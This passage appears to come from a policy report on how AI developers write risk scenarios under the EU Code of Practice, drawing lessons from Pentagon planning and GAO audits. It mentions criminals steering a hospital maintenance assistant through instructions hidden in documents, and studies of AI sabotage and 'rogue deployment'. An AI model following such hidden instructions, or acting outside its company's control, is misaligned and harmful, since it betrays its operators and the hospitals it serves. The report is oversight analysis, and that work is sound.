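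The sum also leaves out how players respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one path of attack against defenders who never adapt. In a game, the hospital might disconnect its laboratory as soon as it sees an alarm, and the criminals might take the same code to the next hospital. The criminals' move would undermine the sum more than the phone call does, because if many hospitals share the flawed software, the same code could work against all of them. The attempts would then not be independent, and the harm could arrive in a single month. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and recommend modelling those separately.

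A game is a poor source of probabilities. If the criminals lock the records in one game out of four, that does not justify using 0.25 in the risk calculation. Even if the four games were a random sample of real attacks, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 percent to 81 percent. The games are not a random sample, because the players and the designers' assumptions affect every game.

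Using the results in this way can also be circular. The hospital game uses two experts' estimates of how often staff notice an intruder. If the developer counts how often the criminals went unnoticed and enters the answer in the risk model, it only gets back the experts' estimates, with noise from the dice. The same estimates might then appear twice in the Model Report, once as expert opinion and once as the result of a wargame.

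The numbers should come from tests of the model, crime statistics, trials with real staff and, where none of these exist, experts who give ranges. Watching the game may help the experts, since they might notice a step they had overlooked. They should write down their estimates before and after the game, with a reason for each change. Seeing Red find a new way in is a good reason to raise an estimate. If the only reason is that the attack now feels more real, the developer should probably keep the first estimate.

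## Detecting scenarios written to favour a programme or a product

In the hospital calculation, the developer could defend an expected harm of €10 million a year or one of €160 million, depending on how capable it assumed the criminals were. It wants to sell the model, which gives it a reason to prefer the lower figure. Armed services have a similar conflict of interest when they help write the scenarios on which their own budgets are based. Officials and outside critics have long accused them of choosing scenarios that suit their weapons.

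### What auditors found in the Pentagon

GAO found that in the 1990s, when the US armed services still chose their own assumptions, each service's analyses tended to favour the forces and way of fighting it already preferred. Senior leaders struggled to get past arguments over whose assumptions were right. When the Pentagon began a new strategic review in 2001, GAO's *Defense Planning* advised it to use realistic assumptions.

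The Pentagon's common scenarios, introduced in 2002 with three layers of detail, were meant to solve this. But according to the Joint Staff, nothing in the system stopped a service from getting its favoured forces into the shared starting point. It could include any unit already in its budget plan, because the goal was to overwhelm the enemy. If the service then stayed close to the starting point in its own analysis, it was sure to find that it needed the forces it already planned to have.

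The evidence for GAO's main findings varies in strength:

| Finding | Who or what supports it | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The services' analyses rarely departed from the forces already planned | Pentagon guidance, examples of the services' work, and officials from several offices | Strong |
| All four services tended to assume that their units would be ready for war | Officials, and the services' own reports of readiness problems | Strong, but official guidance told them to assume it |
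| The services avoided or held back analyses that might put their forces at risk | Officials from the services and from the three offices that ran the system | Fairly strong, because some of the services' own people admitted it |
| The services got favoured forces written into the starting point | Officials from the three offices | An allegation by people who argue with the services over forces and budgets |

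The Pentagon classified the details of the questionable assumptions, so GAO's public report does not name any weapon that a service protected in this way.

Service officials gave GAO a more innocent explanation for seldom testing alternatives. Most of each year's budget goes on pay, existing units, signed contracts and other fixed costs, so they expected to change only a little and saw little reason to have their few analysts study bolder options. Secrecy rules also made it harder to share results. These reasons are plausible, and an untested assumption does not prove that somebody was protecting a programme.

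The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but objected that parts of the report reflected the views of particular offices. It also said that the services routinely varied their assumptions for internal use. GAO replied that it had attributed the views to the people who held them, and that important assumptions remained untested. The point about internal use does not help the services much, because if they kept the results to themselves, senior leaders still lacked that information. The Pentagon's 2016 guidance had asked for analysis of risk instead of a defence of predetermined force levels, so its leaders had apparently noticed the same problem.

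GAO's only example that names a weapon is the Air Force's F-35 study, which favoured buying munitions over buying the fighter faster. GAO lists it among the studies senior leaders ordered, and describes the changes they asked for as fairly small. Even so, when the Air Force had to vary its own purchases, it reached an answer that its fighter programme would not have chosen.

### The seven wars of 1992

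In February 1992 an unidentified official leaked 70 pages of secret Pentagon war scenarios to the *New York Times*. Smith (1992), in *US in search of new enemies*, lists the seven wars and crises:

- Iraq invades Kuwait again.
- North Korea attacks South Korea.
- Both of these happen at once.
- Russia attacks Lithuania through Poland, with support from Belarus.
- A coup in Panama threatens access to the canal.
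- A coup in the Philippines endangers 5,000 resident Americans.
- A new hostile power builds up its forces to compete with the United States around the world.

Smith, a fierce critic of the military budget, quotes the newspaper's account of the leaker's motive. The official believed that people in the military were trying "to invent a menu of alarming war scenarios" to prevent further cuts in forces and weapons.

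Admiral David Jeremiah, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered questions about the scenarios at a Senate hearing covered in Stars and Stripes' *Russian war scenario drawn up* (1992). He said that the Pentagon had reduced some 70 contingencies to a few, and that these were meant to help each service work out whether it was prepared and where it would fall short, not to serve as battle plans. The Pentagon had not used them for the 1993 budget but intended to use them for the 1994 to 1999 budgets. His answer confirmed that the scenarios were for budgeting, as defence planning scenarios always are, but did not establish whether anyone had written them to protect a budget.

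Zalmay Khalilzad's office drafted the Pentagon's planning guidance in 1992. In The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?*, he describes the scenarios as illustrative and plausible, and says his team developed them to test proposed forces. But he also recalls that President George H. W. Bush was committed to a "base force" of at least 1.6 million troops, though it was less clear why he wanted that many.

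The government released the scenario document in full in 2023. According to the summary in The Black Vault's *Defense Planning Guidance, 1994-1999*, planners were to use the scenarios to check whether defence programmes provided enough combat power, mobility, readiness and supplies. Each scenario combined a plausible threat with "achievable military objectives". If "achievable" meant achievable with the planned force, the scenarios could hardly have shown that the force was too small.

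The order of events supports a weaker version of the leaker's charge. The president had settled on a minimum force before there was a clear strategy to explain it, so the scenarios could test or justify that minimum but were not the original reason for it. The Pentagon also considered costs from the start. In a cover memo to *FY 1994-1999 Defense Planning Guidance*, officials asked reviewers to make sure the draft was "fiscally realistic". This is sensible, since nobody can carry out a strategy they can't afford, and it does not show that anyone invented a threat. The administration was also planning to cut defence spending by $50 billion over five years, though many Democrats in Congress wanted larger cuts.

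One of them was Les Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. That same week, he was urging colleagues to support a force that could handle another conflict like the 1991 Gulf War and rotate its troops over a long period. His proposed force had nine active army divisions and 340 ships, compared with 12 divisions and 450 ships in the administration's plan. Aspin wanted larger cuts, so his choice of war also suited his purpose.

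Smith called the first three scenarios "clearly absurd" and mocked the one about Lithuania. A year later Aspin, by then defense secretary, based his two-war standard on the first three. In 2014 RAND began its games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. People protecting a budget can still choose a real danger, so finding a motive does not settle whether a scenario is worth studying.

Critics made similar accusations about other Pentagon work of the period. When part of the 1992 guidance itself leaked in March, John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution complained to the Los Angeles Times (1992) that officials were trying to justify a confrontational policy "in the absence of an enemy". MERIP's *Iran and the Virtual Reality of US War Games* (1995) is about Global 92, a game that nearly 1,000 officers and planners attended at the Naval War College. The designers had Iran attack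 Saudi Arabia with cruise missiles and aircraft, close the Strait of Hormuz and deploy ballistic missiles with chemical warheads. MERIP argued that the Pentagon needed an enemy strong enough to justify Cold War weapons. MERIP was inferring a motive, though, and a navy can have honest reasons to practise against a demanding opponent.

### How a developer's incentives differ

An armed service gains from a threat that only its own programme can meet. But the threat can be too strong for this purpose, because an enemy that could shoot down all the bombers would not help an air force argue for buying them. The service therefore has a reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength in some respects and its own side's in others. It might credit the enemy with a large army and assume that its own crews are fully trained.

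Because a developer gains from releasing its model, it could write scenarios that understate the threat, for instance by making the criminals clumsy. It could also describe a serious threat that its safeguards already handle, which is harder to notice because the scenario still looks frightening. For example, the developer of a model that is very good at refusing dangerous requests could write grim scenarios in which the attackers openly ask for what they want.

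Not everyone at the company has the same interest. A safety team, like an armed service, may get more staff and computing power if it describes a threat that only it can handle. A company might also exaggerate a danger to advertise its model's capabilities or to support rules that would burden its competitors. A reviewer should check for both exaggeration and understatement, but expect understatement more often because a release brings in money.

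The armed services at least had rivals who knew the subject. A naval officer has every reason to look for mistakes in an Air Force scenario, and in the 1990s this rivalry exposed the services' assumptions, although it did not settle which were right. Rivalry works less well when nobody has to lose. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, told Bertuca that "right now, everybody wins" and that, without a common discussion, the different offices simply did what they wanted.

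Developers seldom see each other's scenarios. They send their Model Reports to the AI Office under confidentiality rules, and the public gets at most a summary with sensitive details removed. A competitor's engineers might immediately spot an unrealistic attacker in a scenario, but they will probably never read the scenario, and neither will the hospitals that would suffer from the mistake.

More openness might also discourage candour. Adam Winkleman, the Pentagon analyst who defended the looser process that followed the common scenarios, told Bertuca that it was hard to get people to be transparent "if you're holding the budget over" them. He said the new process would not be the sole basis for any budget decision. The AI Office can't make developers a similar offer, because the purpose of a Model Report is to justify releasing a model. Under the Code's recitals, reporting a serious incident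 is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the recitals give no such assurance to a developer who writes an alarming scenario.

### How the Code rewards finding nothing new

The Code gives developers a more specific reason not to think of new scenarios. Appendix 2.2, which Zacherl reproduces, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, the safe reference model. The older model must have reached the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

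The new model has to meet three conditions, which the developer checks separately for each risk:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no differences in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

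If a model qualifies, the developer does not need to have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk, give such evaluators free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly reports. Most of these exemptions remove scrutiny by outsiders, who are the people most likely to notice a missing scenario.

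The second condition limits how far a developer can exploit this, because a much more capable model will fail it however the scenarios are written. The developer must also explain in the Model Report how the new model meets each condition. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The scenarios matter most for models that are no more capable than their predecessors but which people will use differently. Suppose a developer releases a cheaper model, no better at hacking than the last one, and a customer builds it into software that maintains hospital computers. Criminals might no longer need to break in, because they could trick an assistant already inside the network. The benchmark scores would not reveal this danger. The third condition should still prevent the exemption, but only if someone has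 thought of the danger.

The Code's glossary does not define "materially different", so a developer can more easily claim that nothing has changed if its first scenarios were vague. For example, if the old scenario was only "criminals use the model to attack essential services", the developer can argue that the trick with the assistant is the same scenario. A reference model from before July 2025 may have no scenarios under the Code, so the developer would have to write both the old and the new scenarios for the comparison.

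The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in the second and third conditions, but not in the first. A developer must therefore allow for errors in its benchmark scores, but not for the possibility that it failed to imagine something.

A practical definition would be that a scenario is materially different if it requires a test or safeguard that the old assessment did not include. The hospital assistant would qualify because the developer would have to test whether criminals can control it through instructions hidden in the documents it reads.

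### Indirect evidence about developers

Stelling and colleagues found some warning signs in the 12 safety frameworks they scored. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. Without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted to new evidence or lowered its standards. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as cyberattacks. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry.

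None of this is a documented case of a developer shaping a scenario around a product, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To document such a case, an investigator would probably need the same kind of access GAO had to internal documents and to officials willing to criticise their colleagues.

### Tests for a reviewer

It is easier for a reviewer to find out whether a choice in how a scenario was written changed the decision to release the model than to find out why somebody made that choice. The reviewer can rarely prove the reason and usually doesn't need to.

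The first thing to try is to reverse the assumption that helps the developer most. Suppose it accepts the stronger version of the hospital criminals, who would cause €160 million of expected harm a year, and has set its limit at €50 million. It justifies the release by assuming that its account monitoring stops 90 percent of the attempts before they get anywhere. The reviewer can vary that one number:

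| Share of attempts that the monitoring stops | Expected harm per year | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 percent | €16 million | Yes |
| 69 percent | About €50 million | Just |
| 50 percent | €80 million | No |
| None | €160 million | No |

The developer and the reviewer can now discuss whether there is good evidence that the monitoring stops at least 69 percent of attempts, which is much more useful than discussing whether it "works". If the decision had stayed the same without any monitoring, the assumption would not have mattered, whatever the reason for making it.

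The reviewer should choose which assumption to reverse. When the Pentagon updated three of its scenarios in 2018, it listed things for the services to vary but only encouraged them to do so, and officials doubted they would.

Next, the reviewer can ask the developer to write, for each important safeguard, one scenario that gets around it. For example, the criminals might get past the account monitoring by bribing an employee of a legitimate security company, whose account would be expected to show hacking activity. The developer then has to show that another safeguard would stop them, explain why the scenario is too unlikely to matter, or admit that the risk is unacceptable. If the case for release depends on that safeguard, its failure also belongs among the conditions that Measure 7.2 requires the developer to list.

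A fair objection to this test is that anyone can invent an attack that defeats any safeguard. The Project on Defense Alternatives complained about "uncertainty hawks" in the Pentagon, who took any danger seriously if it seemed remotely possible. The reviewer should therefore have to explain how the criminals would find such an employee and what they could afford to pay. The developer should be free to reject the scenario by giving its reasons in writing. Asking for only one case per safeguard also keeps the work manageable.

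A reviewer can also check whether the scenario was written before the decision it supports. The base force of 1992 shows why this matters. If a company chose its safeguards and announced a launch date before it wrote any scenarios, the scenarios may still be good, but the reviewer should ask what else the company considered. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so the Office could ask for the dates and for any variations the company tried but left out of its report. The services' internal studies are a reason to think such variations may exist.

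Finally, the reviewer should ask which result would have stopped the release, and when the developer wrote that down. The developer has to define a capability tier that the model has not yet reached, so the developer should be able to name a result in the hospital scenario that would have put the model in that tier. An example would be taking over a defended network in more than two of ten attempts.

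The reviewer can ask the same question about the developer's earlier models. If no scenario has ever delayed a release or changed a safeguard, the models may all have been safe, or the scenarios may have had no influence. In its 2016 guidance, the Pentagon admitted that the large shifts in US military spending since the end of the Cold War had come from wars and major budget cuts, not from its analysis of scenarios.

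## Who should write, own and check the scenarios

A scenario needs a reviewer who can test it for bias, with access to the details and enough independence to give an unwelcome answer. The Pentagon has divided this work in several ways, but none fully succeeded.

### Writing scenarios and comparing the results

In the 1990s each US armed service chose its own assumptions. From 2002 three central offices wrote a common set, but nobody had the job of comparing what the services did with it. According to GAO, the Pentagon acknowledged in its 2016 guidance that it had no body or process for analysing the forces as a whole. Officials said senior leaders could not use the system to find out whether the combined forces would win a particular war, or how moving money between services would affect the outcome.

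The Pentagon compared the services' proposals mainly during the yearly budget review, which left little time for analysis and covered only selected topics. The Navy wanted to expand its fleet by up to 25 percent, and the Air Force wanted 24 percent more squadrons. Both plans might have been sensible, but nobody could say which would help more in the same war.

The Joint Staff proposed dropping the separate process and letting each office carry out its existing legal duties. GAO pointed out that the Pentagon had created the common scenarios because those duties left a gap. In 2019 GAO recommended that the Pentagon find a way to compare competing analyses, and suggested a separate body as one option.

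The Pentagon set up the Analysis Working Group rather than an independent body for joint analysis. The group's members come from the same three offices that ran the old system, plus the chief data officer, according to GAO's audit of Pentagon wargaming, *Defense Analysis* (2023). These offices have the data and the authority to use it, but two of them had already withdrawn from the previous system. The Pentagon's experience can't show whether an independent body would have done better or worse.

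The EU's AI Office could compare developers' analyses, because it already receives a Model Report from every developer who follows the safety chapter. Suppose three developers each argue that their model would add little to the danger for hospitals, since the criminals could use a competitor's model instead. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks that allow for this kind of comparison with competitors' models. Each argument might look reasonable alone, but someone who reads all three reports will notice that the developers are using each other's models to justify their own. The Code does not assign the AI Office the task of comparing reports, because it sets out duties for developers only.

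### Ten recommendations on wargaming

The Pentagon's wargames had even less central direction than its scenarios. GAO found that no office was responsible for all the games. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff kept results in separate systems that did not routinely exchange data. Nobody had to put results in the central repository unless a special fund had paid for the game.

None of the five services had standard education or qualifications for the people who run games. Officials used ten different guides to good practice, but this probably did less harm, because GAO found 13 principles the guides had in common.

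The Pentagon had also never assessed the risks of relying on outside providers. Strategic Command ran nearly all its games with government staff, while Indo-Pacific Command, whose region includes China, relied almost entirely on outsiders. Many organisations had little choice but to use outsiders. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or a field such as space, told GAO they lacked the resources they needed for wargaming. The Naval War College could meet only about 40 percent of the demand for its games.

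GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. By 2026 GAO counted three as implemented:

| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the use of in-house and outside providers, then deal with any problems | 2 | 0 |
| Share game data, keep a calendar of games, and require organisations to report their plans | 3 | 0 |
| Evaluate standard education and qualifications, with one recommendation for each service | 5 | 3 (Navy, Air Force, Space Force) |

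By December 2025, the Pentagon had not updated GAO on the seven open recommendations. It may have done some of the work, but all five recommendations that need action across the department remain open. The three recommendations that have been implemented each required one service to set standards for its own staff. The Navy, for example, now has qualification requirements for game directors, developers and analysts, and a two-week introductory course.

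AI companies may well follow the same pattern. Each could train its own scenario writers within months, but a shared library of scenarios would not be built until somebody took responsibility for it.

### How a sponsor influences an outside provider

A sponsor still has influence over an outsider it hires. It chooses the question and often controls access to the necessary secrets. An outsider who wants another contract also has good reason to work out which answer the sponsor would like, even if nobody asks for it.

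Officials from one military service told GAO that contractors might design games to please their sponsors. Staff at one combatant command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to suggest buying systems it sold.

The sponsor's wishes can also influence a game through its players. If the executive who wants to release a model plays the AI company in the hospital game, the other players know which result would please him. In his 2014 article *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin called these three groups the "three witches" of wargaming, who can spoil a game.

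Some wargame providers have safeguards for their objectivity. The research centres that the Pentagon sponsors can refuse a game if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. Contractors told GAO that they separate their wargaming staff from the people who sell equipment. The Naval War College is part of the Navy, but its game staff can resist pressure because they do not report to the sponsors of their games. They are better protected than an outside contractor who depends on one customer.

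Outsiders also tend to know less. Pentagon officials said that providers without access to secret information had produced less realistic games, from which participants drew wrong conclusions. An outside red cell that couldn't see how an AI company monitors accounts would have the same problem, because it could only guess how criminals might get past the monitoring.

### Where the Code requires independence

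Measure 8.1, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, divides responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. A developer can satisfy it with this arrangement:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process.
- **Ownership:** the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** an executive outside research and products supports the process, which includes conducting risk assessments.
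- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate, with outside help "as appropriate".

Writing scenarios is part of risk assessment, so it belongs most naturally with the executive outside research and products. But the Measure does not mention scenarios, and it also makes the risk owners responsible for managing the assessment process, so a company could let the head of product's staff write them. A reviewer should ask who approved each scenario and whom that person reports to.

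Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent external evaluators only for "model evaluations", which are part of risk analysis (Measure 3.2). Scenarios are part of risk identification (Measure 2.2), so the requirement does not apply to them.

This limits what independent testing can achieve, because outside testers take their attackers from the developer's scenario. Even skilled and honest testers could spend a month testing against an attacker who is too weak, although the Code separately requires state-of-the-art testing, which reduces this danger. The list of information that testers must receive includes the model's specifications, relevant training data and past test results, but not the scenarios. The list is a minimum, and testers should ask for the scenarios too, because they can't match an attacker whose description they haven't read.

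The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control when reaching conclusions. A contractor who depended on one developer's commissions for a living would presumably fail this test. The definition also mentions contractual safeguards, so an ordinary fee is probably acceptable, but it does not specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one company.

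A developer may go without outside testers if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The AI Office can use the Model Report to check the developer's reasoning, because the report must include modelling results and assumptions (Measure 7.3) and failure conditions (Measure 7.2). Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to explain how it decided to proceed and to say whether outsiders influenced the decision, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

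The report is due only when the developer puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. So nobody outside the company has to examine the scenarios before release.

### What outside reviewers have found so far

Some developers have voluntarily allowed more scrutiny than this. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*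 (2025).

METR also had unredacted access to the company's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions and promised to publish an updated review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinion. Any outside reviewer should make the same commitment, because otherwise a developer could publish a different text from the one the reviewer approved.

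In these reviews METR was responding to a case that the developer had written. In the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote the assessment itself, covering the risk of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The term roughly means AI agents operating inside a company without its permission or control. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The exercise shows that competitors will sometimes let the same outsider examine the same risk, but all four took part voluntarily, and a less confident company could have refused.

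Published safety frameworks contain much less to review. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta highest on risk modelling, at 41 percent, followed by xAI at 31 percent. The other ten developers scored between 4 and 29 percent. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or pathways to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, attackers automate the entire takeover of a well-protected company network for much less than the black-market price of such a service. No developer published the probability or severity of its scenarios. Only Anthropic mentioned outside validation of threat models, and only for the security of its models.

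The scores cover only what companies publish in these frameworks, and a company can score well on scenarios without having good safeguards. xAI came second on risk modelling but last, with 5 percent, on measures for reducing risk.

SaferAI, where Stelling and her colleagues did this work, had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third overall. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But the overlap is a reminder that few people know enough to review these documents, and developers want to hire them too.

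### Four ways to divide the work

Developers could keep writing all the scenarios, the AI Office could issue a common set, companies could share theirs, or the three sources could be combined and checked by an outside red cell:

| Arrangement | Main gain | Main cost | Who proposes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each developer writes its own | The authors know the model and its safeguards, and can update quickly | They can choose scenarios that suit the release, and outsiders can't compare the results | The Code; some experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop, as a first step |
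| The AI Office issues a common set | Results become comparable, and no developer can weaken the attacker | The set goes out of date, companies prepare only for what is in it, and the Office needs more specialists | Apparently nobody yet, as a compulsory set; the Commission is paying for scenarios for the Office's own use |
| Developers share scenarios | Competitors who know the subject can spot mistakes | Companies must reveal secrets, and may settle on the same comfortable assumptions | The Code's recitals, in general terms; Jackson and colleagues discuss shared components |
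| A mixed set with an outside red cell | Common cases allow comparison, and outsiders can add what the developer missed | It costs the most and needs scarce experts with access to secrets | Closest to the workshop's division between developers and outside evaluators |

Leaving everything to developers is the cheapest option and the easiest to start with. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, which outside evaluators could then validate, challenge or extend. Without that outside evaluation, the arrangement resembles the Pentagon's in the 1990s.

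The AI Office could publish a common set of scenarios without any change to the Code. Measure 2.1 already requires developers to take relevant information from the Office into account when they list possible risks, and Measure 3.3 extends this requirement to their risk modelling. Developers would have to consider a published scenario but would not have to adopt it.

The Office may struggle to write good scenarios alone. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in July 2025, in a statement that Zacherl reproduces, that nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted a unit for this, and supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. The scenario workshops that the Commission is paying FAR.AI and other contractors to hold should help.

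A common set would last longer if it described only the threat, as in level 1 of the hospital scenario, and left the attack methods and tests to documents that are quicker to replace. Companies could still prepare only for the published cases, as guards at one nuclear plant did, so developers would still need scenarios outside the set.

**Shared scenarios.** Companies could share the structure of a scenario without sharing every detail. Workshop participants thought the structure was often more useful to others than the exact numbers, and less sensitive. In the hospital example, developers could share the five steps of the attack and keep their estimates and monitoring details private. Cybersecurity already has a public catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues note that nothing equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

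Companies would also need protection before they disclosed an alarming scenario. Participants suggested legal "safe harbours" for people who report risks in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because airlines hesitated to share information directly with their regulator.

They also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines independent studies into one assessment. But that panel works by consensus, which lets governments push for cautious conclusions. AI companies would have similar reasons to push for low estimates of risk.

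**A mixed set** looks like the best choice for scenarios on which a release depends. For cyberattack, the AI Office might supply one common threat, such as the criminals who extort hospitals, and the developer would add five scenarios of its own. An outside red cell, given the model's test results and a description of the safeguards, would then read the drafts and add up to three more. The developer would have to analyse each addition or reject it in writing, and attach the red cell's reply to the Model Report.

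The red cell should not sell the developer any other service. Workshop participants warned against letting an organisation audit a developer it had previously helped. The developer should not choose a friendly red cell either. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research, and the AI Office could try it by drawing from a list of qualified groups.

Finding enough reviewers will be difficult. If the safety chapter covers 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters assumed, reviewing one model per company for each of the four compulsory risks would take 20 to 60 reviews. Red cells should therefore start with models that are clearly more capable than any the developer has released before. If a developer calls a model "similarly safe", the red cell could spend a day asking only whether people might use it in a materially different way.

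The AI Office could encourage this under the existing text. Measure 8.1 provides for outside assurance "as appropriate", and the recitals require developers to read the chapter together with the Office's guidance. The Office could say in that guidance that outside assurance is appropriate whenever the case for releasing a model depends on the developer's own scenarios.
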